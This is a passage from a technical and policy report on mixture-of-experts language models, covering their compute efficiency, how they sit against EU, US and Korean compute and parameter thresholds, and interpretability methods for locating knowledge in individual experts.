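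The same factor $g$ also applies to model size. With equal training data, a sparse model matches a dense model that has $g$ times its active parameters. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B runs about 3.5% of its experts and has 3 billion active parameters, so a $g$ of 7 would make it equivalent to a dense model with about 21 billion parameters, well below the 35 billion it stores.

### Whether the gain grows with scale

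No published experiment compares a sparse and a dense model at 10^25 FLOP, so the right-hand column of the table rests on a formula fitted to runs more than ten thousand times smaller. Whether to believe it depends on how the two scaling curves differ. Suppose dense loss falls as $pC^{-q}$ and sparse loss as $p'C^{-q'}$. Setting them equal gives

$$g=\left(\frac{p}{p'}\right)^{1/q}C^{\,q'/q-1}$$

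If extra experts improve only the constant, $q'$ equals $q$ and $g$ is the same at every scale, but if they also steepen the curve, $g$ grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) covers this distinction in theory, including how experts can mainly change constants.

Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of sparse models changes with scale. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it fades beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues found that it grows, and they attribute the earlier result to a fixed dataset, which left large sparse models undertrained. Abnar and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of sparsity on loss across the compute budgets they tested. Estimates of the size of the advantage also differ. In 2024, Ludziejewski and colleagues put the factor above 10, which Tian and colleagues attribute partly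 to that study's sparser models and partly to its use of the same training settings throughout.

It seems reasonable to assume that the sparse designs of 2026 match dense models trained with 3 to 7 times as much compute, and that a coarse design like Mixtral's matches one trained with twice as much. The ratio could exceed 10 at the scale of the legal thresholds. If the Ling formula holds that far, a sparse run of about 9 × 10^23 FLOP would match a dense run of 10^25 FLOP, which uses about 11 times as much compute. These figures assume tuned training, enough data, and a model designed for low loss per FLOP. Not every model is designed that way. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* cites the Ling law as its guide but puts the speed of the finished model ahead of strictly compute-optimal training.

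### Recall and reasoning

Loss averages over every kind of text, so two models with equal loss can differ in what they do well. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mixture of Parrots* that extra experts mainly improve recall. They had small models memorise invented phone books, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. Adding experts barely helped models find the shortest path through a graph, but widening a dense model improved its performance.

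The paper's theory supports the same conclusion. To memorise $n$ random sequences, a dense model needs on the order of $n$ parameters, all of them active. A sparse model can split the sequences among $K$ experts, so each token needs only about $n/K + Km$ active parameters, where $m$ is the length of the hidden state and the second term is the router. For $n$ = 10^8, $m$ = 100 and $K$ = 1,000, the sparse model needs 200,000 active parameters per token and the dense model 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. On path problems, adding experts does not help if each one is too narrow to hold the whole graph, and the paper proves for one-layer models that no number of experts is enough.

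On ordinary benchmarks, however, Jelassi and colleagues mostly compared models with equal total parameters. The dense model then uses far more compute, so its lead in mathematics might not hold at equal compute. Among models that predicted text equally well, the sparse ones did better on tests of factual knowledge and about as well on reasoning.

The pairs described above come closer to an answer. The table gives scores in percent.

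| Test | Dense, 4.1 billion | Sparse, 26.7 billion, same compute | Dense, 6.1 billion | Sparse, 17.5 billion, a seventh of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | – | – |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 31.7 | 35.4 |
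| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 35.7 |

At equal compute, the sparse model scores higher than the dense model on every benchmark, with the largest gain in school mathematics. With a seventh of the compute, it still roughly matches the dense model except on BBH, where it trails by 12 points, so the compute saving for that kind of task must have been well below sevenfold. Individual benchmark results deserve limited trust, though. Tian and colleagues report a higher score for the sparse model on HumanEval-Plus (51.8) than on HumanEval, even though HumanEval-Plus applies stricter checks to the same programming problems.

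*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test. It compares families of models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, all trained on 125 billion tokens. As the number of experts grew, accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell, even though the training loss was still improving. A separate set of models trained on code showed the same rise and fall on programming tests. Only models with many active parameters showed the decline; those with few gained from sparsity on both kinds of task. The pattern remained after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and when the final answer was chosen by majority vote over 128 answers.

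Reasoning performance peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that each expert sees too little data below that ratio and that the model has too few parameters above it. They add that a larger corpus might move the optimum towards sparser models. The large mathematics gain in the table is consistent with this, even though the sparse model had only about 10 tokens per parameter, because a sparse model can beat a dense one and still have more parameters than is best for its data.

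Most large models of 2026 have more than 20 tokens per total parameter. From the counts in the previous section, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 21, Trinity Large 43 and Beam 47. Kimi K2 had 15. Nobody has shown that the figure of 20 carries over to models a hundred times larger, but if it does, few of them lose much reasoning ability from lack of data.

A hazard that depends on knowledge, such as recalling which steps of a pathogen protocol usually fail, should therefore grow with total parameters, so training compute will understate it for a sparse model. None of these studies ran WMDP, a four-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which would be the natural way to check this. For a hazard that depends on skill, such as finding and exploiting a new software flaw, active parameters and the amount of data matter more. Sparsity's advantage is less certain here,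 but the gains in mathematics and programming at equal compute suggest it is not zero. Skill of this kind also depends heavily on later reinforcement learning, which these experiments hardly cover.

### Other sources of progress

Sparsity is one of several ways to get more from the same compute, and most of the others also work for dense models. Moonshot says *Kimi K3* has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, and attributes the gain to combined changes in attention, depth, experts, training and data. K2 ran one in 48 of its routed experts and K3 runs one in 56. Based on K2's scaling results, that increase in sparsity would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.05, so nearly all of the 2.5-fold gain came from the other changes.

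Some of the gain may have come from the shape of the experts. K3 uses a version of the design in *LatentMoE* (2026), which compresses the hidden state before it reaches the experts. This allows more experts, and more active ones, for the same FLOPs and parameter count, which raises accuracy. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* replaces about a quarter of the idle expert parameters with a table whose entries the model looks up by short word sequences. At equal compute and total size, MMLU rose from 57.4 to 60.4 and BBH from 50.9 to 55.9.

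How training data is prepared also affects capability. While developing K2, Moonshot found that a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions of a set of encyclopedia text scored 28.9% on a factual quiz, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than its predecessor, which was also sparse, but reports gains of over 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. It attributes these gains largely to better data processing.

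Switching from a dense to a sparse design gives a large, one-time reduction in the compute needed for a given capability. Further sparsity reduces it by progressively less in absolute terms as memory and communication requirements grow. Better data and training methods can keep lowering the compute needed in both dense and sparse models, so a compute threshold corrected only for sparsity would soon be out of date again.

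## Placing a sparse model against legal size and compute thresholds

Laws classify AI models by either parameter count or training compute. A sparse model's parameters can be counted in two ways, because none of the legal texts below specifies whether to include idle experts. Compute thresholds avoid this ambiguity, but they can place a sparse model in a lower class than an equally capable dense model.

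### Rules that count parameters

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which for a language model mostly means predicting the next token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B meets the parameter threshold whether we count all 35 billion of its parameters or only the 3 billion active ones. For smaller models, the classification can depend on which parameters we count. The sparse model that Tian and colleagues trained to test their formula has 17.5 billion total parameters but only 0.855 billion active ones, so it reaches a billion only if the count includes inactive experts.

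The 35-billion-parameter model also changes class under US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that contains at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B meets the size condition if all 35 billion of its parameters count, but not if only the 3 billion active ones do. The order gave no rule for sparse models, though the word "contains" fits the total better. In practice nobody had to settle the question, because the interim reporting duty depended on compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

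Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. The number of parameters comes first, followed by the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex sets no minimum number of parameters and does not define how to count them. Since no single figure decides the outcome, a submission can give both the total and the active count. It should include both because factual recall appears to grow with total parameters, while reasoning depends more on active ones.

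On an ordinary reading, all three texts mean total parameters, since idle experts are still part of the model. A developer could still argue for the active count under recital 98, because the European Commission's guidelines convert the recital's billion parameters into an amount of training compute, which for a sparse model depends on the active count.

### The EU's compute thresholds

A reviewer can classify a model under the AI Act in five steps, using the cumulative compute from the earlier counting section.

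1. Check whether the model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicative test is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes but can do only a narrow task, such as transcription, is out, and a capable model below the line can be in.
2. Check whether its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If so, *Article 51* presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, which makes it a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will.
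3. Consider a rebuttal. The provider can present evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission decides.
4. If the model is below 10^25 FLOP, check whether the Commission has designated it anyway.
5. Check the licence. A free and open-source release without monetisation exempts the provider from some documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. It does not remove the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk.

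The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers use roughly that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. Tian and colleagues' model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, even though its total parameter count is well above the recital's figure. A model with 3 billion active parameters reaches the threshold after training on 5.6 trillion tokens. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the training took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

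At the higher threshold, providers must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. An open-weight developer whose model crosses this threshold also loses an exemption. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules that apply to them.

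The notification duty can arise before training ends, if the provider can reasonably foresee reaching the threshold. A developer as close to the threshold as DeepSeek is with V4-Pro should therefore expect to notify once it adds later training. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training in an eight-bit format does not lower the count.

When a reviewer knows the active count but not the number of tokens, the compute formula still gives the number of tokens at which the model would cross a threshold $C^*$:

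$$D^*=\frac{C^*}{6N_{\text{active}}}$$

Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach 10^25 FLOP at 16.0 trillion training tokens, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion used for Kimi K2. It is probably above that threshold, because training datasets have been growing and reinforcement learning compute also counts. It would reach 10^26 FLOP only at 160 trillion tokens.

### When a fine-tune makes someone a provider

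A company that modifies another developer's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

$$C_{\text{mod}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

The final run of Thomson, the legal and tax model, used at most 3 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 8% to 16% of the compute estimated for the original Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, so Thomson's developers would not become providers of a general-purpose model.

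A reviewer has to count compute the same way for the original training and the update. If the update trains the whole model, with the same number of experts running per token, $6N$ cancels out, so sparsity doesn't affect the ratio and the test depends only on the number of tokens. Thomson would have needed more than 12 trillion tokens, a third of the 36 trillion assumed for the original. But a reviewer who calculated Thomson's compute from its chip-hours and the original's from its 397 billion total parameters would set the threshold at 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times too high.

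If the modifier can neither obtain nor estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Thomson's substitute threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and its run used 9 to 18 times that. The fine-tune would therefore make Thomson a provider only if it could neither obtain nor estimate Alibaba's training compute. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the substitute figures as if they were the main rule, which would misclassify Thomson.

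Modifiers who become providers usually have to document only their own changes and data. But if the model has systemic risk, they take on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these limits. Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or three millionths of the original compute, and harmful fine-tuning can be that small. Such a case will not meet the Commission's numerical test. The Commission could still argue that removing the model's refusals counts as a significant change, because the underlying criterion in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

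The guidelines also leave a gap for models just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose another company gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a training run the size of Thomson's. The cumulative total would be 1.00 to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, at or above the threshold, but the modification would equal only 3% to 6% of the original training compute. The company would therefore not be a provider under the one-third test, and DeepSeek would not have made the change. It is unclear from the guidelines' wording who would have to notify.

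### Thresholds in the United States and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*, it covers general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of these models have safety and transparency duties, and those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

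SB 53 adds the compute of later training to that of the original run, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) also notes. The law has no one-third rule, so even a small fine-tune of a model above 10^26 FLOP produces another model above 10^26 FLOP. The company that ran the fine-tune may then be a "frontier developer", depending on whether it counts as having trained the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe an earlier version, bill S. 6953-B, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of over $100 million, as well as models distilled from such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, including replacing the cost test with a revenue test. Both versions set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP.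 The treatment of distilled models needs checking against the amended statute, because a sparse model distilled from a larger one could fall under that clause even if its own training run was small.

The US Treasury's rule on outbound investment sets lower thresholds and applies directly to the countries where most large open-weight models come from. Since January 2025 it has prohibited certain American investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or 10^24 if they trained mainly on biological sequences. It also requires notification of certain transactions above 10^23 FLOP. A mistake in counting a sparse model's training compute could therefore make a notifiable investment appear prohibited.

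South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties above a training compute threshold, which its enforcement decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. A.X K2, with 33 billion active parameters, would need about 500 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The US AI Diffusion Framework also used 10^26 FLOP, to identify models subject to export controls, but the Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025. Huxiu also mentions an Illinois AI safety law that regulates development, among other activities, without giving a compute threshold.

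### Three sparse models under these rules

The table includes only pre-training compute, so each figure is a minimum. The figures are based on an assumed 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3.5 and 16 to 33 trillion for Kimi K3.

| Rule | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 35 billion / 3 billion | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion |
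| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.5 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.0–2.1 × 10^25 |
| Recital 98: 1 billion parameters | Above on either count | Above on either count | Above on either count |
| Order 14110: tens of billions (revoked) | Above on total, below on active | Above on either count | Above on either count |
| EU general-purpose test: 10^23 | Above | Above | Above |
| EU systemic-risk presumption: 10^25 | Below | About at the line | Probably above |
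| Line for EU modifiers: one third | 2.2 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 or more |
| US outbound rule: 10^23 and 10^25 | Notification range | Top of notification range | Probably prohibition range |
| California, New York and South Korea: 10^26 | Below | Below | Below |

The outbound row shows only the compute test, but whether a given investment is covered also depends on the rule's other conditions. Calculating compute from total parameters would wrongly put DeepSeek-V4-Pro above every compute threshold in the table.

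### The position in December 2026

The EU compute threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to a change, and there has been no sign of one since.

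The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national governance. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, without another such amendment. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, so a reviewer who checks for pending acts should get some warning.

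The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The Commission can now also evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

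The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the legal text requiring a public list of models with systemic risk. That list would be the first place to look up a particular model. Other counts are outside estimates. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Steady growth between the two counts would give roughly 55 to 85 models at the end of 2026, although the studies count models slightly differently.

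Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. It projected over 200 by 2030. Neither count includes fine-tuned versions as separate models.

Counts like these are less reliable for sparse models. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the real figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has described as sparse, is on the list at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure estimated from its scores. If that estimate is too high by the same factor as DeepSeek-V2's, the model's real compute is well below the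 threshold.

### Whether compute thresholds miss capable sparse models

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that training compute measures only one input to a model's development, and they list mixtures of experts among the designs that reduce compute without reducing capability. The three- to sevenfold compute saving estimated in the previous section supports the second claim. DeepSeek-V2's benchmark scores are typical of a model trained with almost five times as much compute, which is within that range, but one model is weak evidence and better training data could explain part of the difference.

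Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also expect thresholds to change what developers build, by encouraging designs that need fewer operations or training runs that stop just below the threshold. This is less convincing, because developers already had strong economic reasons to adopt sparse models, and they cite no developer that cut a run short for legal reasons. Ordinary decisions about cost could also have put DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3% below the EU threshold, so its position is not evidence that the threshold influenced its developer.

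Heim and Koessler (2024) give the main defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold should trigger notification and evaluation, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. Compute has three advantages that no capability measure combines: developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and a threshold based on it spares small developers because training cost rises with compute.

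Heim and Koessler also call compute hard to circumvent, because using less of it generally produces a weaker model. They make this claim for a given architecture and training algorithm, and moving from dense to sparse changes the architecture. However, they estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that keeps scaling up and uses a sparse model to cut compute three- to sevenfold would cross the same threshold only 10 to 17 months later than with a dense model.

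One proposal would count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That argument is weaker now because reinforcement learning takes a much larger share of training compute at some developers. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning compute toward their thresholds.

The first-filter argument is stronger for harmless models that the threshold catches, because the evaluation that follows can clear them. Sparsity creates the opposite problem, in which the threshold misses dangerous models. Those models are not evaluated unless something other than the threshold identifies them.

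Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The practical weakness is that a provider generally has no duty to notify the Commission of a model below 10^25 FLOP, so someone else has to notice it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. The February note also listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority.

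Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention no power in California to designate a model by its capability. Regulators can therefore designate a sparse model below 10^26 FLOP on that basis in the EU but not under SB 53. SB 53 does state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may be needed.

### Possible remedies

The law already provides for periodic revision. The Commission can amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. The difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms justify lowering it, while a growing number of low-risk models above it justifies raising it. In Europe, most of the pressure is to raise it. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would release Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the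 presumption, which would widen the gap for sparse models.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of regulated models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. It would work less well for sparse models, because it rises with the largest run. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, from early 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would already be at least 4.6 × 10^25.

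Regulators could instead multiply a sparse model's compute by its efficiency advantage over a dense one. Heim and Koessler discuss a broader version, effective compute, and conclude that it tracks risk better but is much harder to measure. Uncertainty about the multiplier would affect which models cross a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which becomes 7.5 × 10^24 with a factor of three and 1.8 × 10^25 with a factor of seven, so only the larger factor would put it above a threshold of 10^25.

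Another approach is to regulate developers based on, for example, their revenue or research spending. Such a rule does not depend on a model's architecture, and it can cover models that a company uses internally before release, which Huxiu criticises the EU's market-based definitions for leaving out. California's revenue test is different because it applies only after a developer has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A rule based only on the developer's size would miss a small company that releases the weights of a very capable sparse model.

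Capability tests address the problem most directly, because they measure what a model can do regardless of how many experts ran during training. They are expensive and come late, and the Commission warns that outside evaluators' methods may be inconsistent. These objections are weaker for open-weight models. Anyone with enough hardware can download and test one, so the AI Office could screen new releases with a few inexpensive benchmarks and save full evaluations for those that score close to the most advanced models. The screening would need to include fine-tuned versions, because a third party can change what an open-weight model will do with far less compute than the threshold in any of these laws.

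## Finding which experts hold a piece of knowledge

A capability test can show that a model contains hazardous knowledge, but not where that knowledge is stored, which matters to anyone who hopes to delete it. In a dense model, researchers have to search among neurons, the values in a feed-forward block's hidden layer. A sparse model is already divided into experts, which are easier to monitor and switch off, although there are many of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 10,240 routed experts, with 256 in each of its 40 layers.

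The methods below are ordered from weakest evidence to strongest. Counting how often the router picks each expert takes little compute and gives a list of candidates. Switching an expert off is the only method that tests whether the model needs it, and so far researchers have mostly tried this on obscure trivia.

### Counting how often the router picks an expert

The simplest method is to run texts from one field through the model and record the share of tokens for which the router picks each expert. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts and all are picked equally often, that share is 8/256, or 3.1%. Suppose the router picks expert A for 20% of the tokens in biology papers and expert B for 6%. Both are above chance, but we can't tell whether A specializes in biology without checking general text, where the router may pick A just as often.

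| Expert | Biology text | General text | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 18% | 2 points | 1.1 |
| B | 6% | 1% | 5 points | 6 |

Expert A ranks first by raw frequency, but B ranks first by the difference. A is used often on all kinds of text and may handle something as ordinary as common grammar. Jin and colleagues use the difference to choose experts for their relocation method, because raw frequency tends to select general-purpose ones. The difference still somewhat favours experts that are used often. An expert with 40% on biology and 30% on general text would rank above B, although it is used only a third more often on biology than on general text, so the ratio is worth calculating too.

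*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that heavy use of an expert in a domain can be a misleading sign that the expert holds that domain's knowledge. The study sorted the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into nine domains, including biomedicine, and ranked each layer's experts by average routing weight in each domain. The top of the ranking barely changed between domains. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model with 128 experts per layer, the average overlap corresponds to about seven of the top eight experts. The top experts also barely changed in a DeepSeek model that has shared experts for general work. The study may overstate the overlap, because by default it recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions often end the same way whatever their subject.

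Neither frequency nor the difference proves that an expert stores biology. If biology makes up 2% of all text and B's 1% holds for the rest, only 11% of the tokens that B processes are biology:

$$\frac{0.02\times0.06}{0.02\times0.06+0.98\times0.01}\approx 0.11$$

B may also be responding to something that merely accompanies biology, such as Latin names or a citation style. The facts themselves could be stored in another expert, in a shared expert or outside the experts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) concludes that attention layers also store knowledge, at least when they are about as large as the feed-forward layers.

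### Measuring what an expert adds

An expert can run and add almost nothing to the output. Herbst and colleagues therefore rank texts by the size of an expert's contribution,

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

which is the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector. An expert with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output of length 6 counts for twice as much as one with a weight of 0.3 and a length of 1. This measures how far the expert moved the hidden state, but not what the move was for.

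To get closer to each expert's purpose, they had a language model write a one-sentence label for the expert from the 20 texts where its contribution peaked. For 30 experts in OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, they then generated new sentences that each label implied. One label, for example, implied that the expert should run on a "the" in "the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. In most cases the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer for raising the score of the expected word. A place in the top eight is weak evidence, since only eight experts run per token. The control is stronger evidence, because the expert ran consistently on its own sentences, while on sentences written for other experts the router did not select it 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected by chance. The labels therefore predict when an expert runs, at least on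 sentences written to fit them.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Sparse probing is a way to find which neurons inside an expert track a given property. The researcher collects tokens with and without the property, finds the $k$ neurons whose average activity differs most between the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on them. If the classifier is accurate with only one neuron, that neuron tracks the property closely.

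Herbst and colleagues did this for 58 properties in 12 models. In sparse models, a single neuron often came close to the best possible score, while dense models usually needed several. The advantage was greater in models that ran a smaller share of their experts, and it was greater in Qwen3-30B-A3B than in Mixtral. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) had reported the same trend in toy models.

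The set-up somewhat favours sparse models. Herbst and colleagues kept the best score from any layer and any expert, so they chose from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 feed-forward blocks in the dense OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on tokens that its router had already selected. The properties covered grammar, LaTeX, program code and natural-language text, which are quite different from facts about pathogens. A probe also shows only that a classifier can read a property from a neuron, and the information may be passing through the neuron rather than stored there.

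Sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to choose in advance which properties to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept. A language model then reads the texts that activate a latent and labels the latent with a short phrase, such as "Polynomial long division".

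Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained such networks on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since a layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, the strength of an active latent splits exactly into one term per expert. With $w$ for the weights that detect the latent and $b$ for a constant,

$$f = w\cdot y + b=\sum_{j} g_j\,\big(w\cdot E_j(x)\big)+b$$

Suppose two experts run with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and $w\cdot E_j(x)$ is 1 for the first and 6 for the second. Multiplying by the gate weights gives 0.6 and 2.4, so the second expert supplies 80% of the signal despite its smaller gate weight. In the real model, contributions at layer 30 were also more concentrated than gate weights. The largest of the eight gate weights averaged 0.23, while the largest contribution to a latent averaged 0.51 of the total. Zhuo and colleagues count an expert as dominant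 for a latent if it supplies at least 20% of the signal on average, compared with 0.8% if all 128 experts contributed equally. Over half of the roughly one million latents in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two.

They then labelled all 128 experts of layer 30 and grouped the labels into eleven domains. Computing has 28 experts, text form (punctuation, tables, web boilerplate) has 21, mathematics and reasoning has 20, and applied science has 18. Within a domain, experts specialise in different subfields. Of the latents sampled from a Java expert, 87% concerned Java, compared with 2% of those sampled from other experts. Four applied science experts have labels such as "biomedical genetics and disease terminology", and one computing expert covers "cybersecurity and safety risk management".

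This is the most detailed map of a large sparse model's experts so far, but parts of it depend on choices Zhuo and colleagues made. They asked a language model for 6 to 13 groups, "aiming for about 10", so the result of eleven is unsurprising. They limited each label to nine words, which hides an expert's lesser themes. All the labels come from layer 30, where the autoencoder failed to reproduce 25% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 13% and 8% in the other two layers. The researchers did not switch any experts off, although they propose this as the next test.

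In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used autoencoders to explain the router. For each expert, they took the 20 latents that best predicted its selection and counted how many of about 50 topic clusters these fell into. A pure specialist's latents would all fall into one cluster, and 20 random latents would fall into about 17. The averages were 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, about two thirds of the way from pure specialist to random. One cluster is a strict standard, since a field as broad as biology could fill several. However, one expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs, which do not belong to a single broad field.

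### Switching experts off

In a removal test, researchers switch off the suspected experts and give the model the same questions again. The test needs a control because removing any part of a model can impair it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, tried a mild version, multiplying the router scores of "domain experts" by a factor such as 0.8. Mixtral's accuracy at classifying emotions in dialogue fell from 51% to 43%. To attribute this drop to specialised knowledge, we would need to know how accuracy changes after reducing the scores of other experts that are used just as often.

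Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, report the best removal evidence for individual facts. They exploit the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in Romanian and wrongly in Bengali. They worked with Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion total parameters and also picks 8 of 128 routed experts per token. The procedure for each question is as follows:

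1. Ask it in 12 to 42 languages and sort the languages by whether the answer was right.
2. Average each expert's gate weight over all tokens of the question and answer, and subtract that expert's usual weight in the language.
3. Keep the experts with significantly higher weights in the languages where the model was right, provided that the gap between the medians is also large enough.
4. Discard experts in the first and last few layers, and the roughly 5% of experts that carry heavy weight on many different questions.
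5. Switch off the remaining experts, 25 at most, by giving them the lowest router score in the layer, so that others take their place.

The required gap in step 3 matters because a significance test at the 5% level could flag over 200 of GLM's 4,480 candidate experts by chance. The method picked about 20 experts per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen, or roughly 0.3% of the total. The table shows how often a previously correct answer became wrong.

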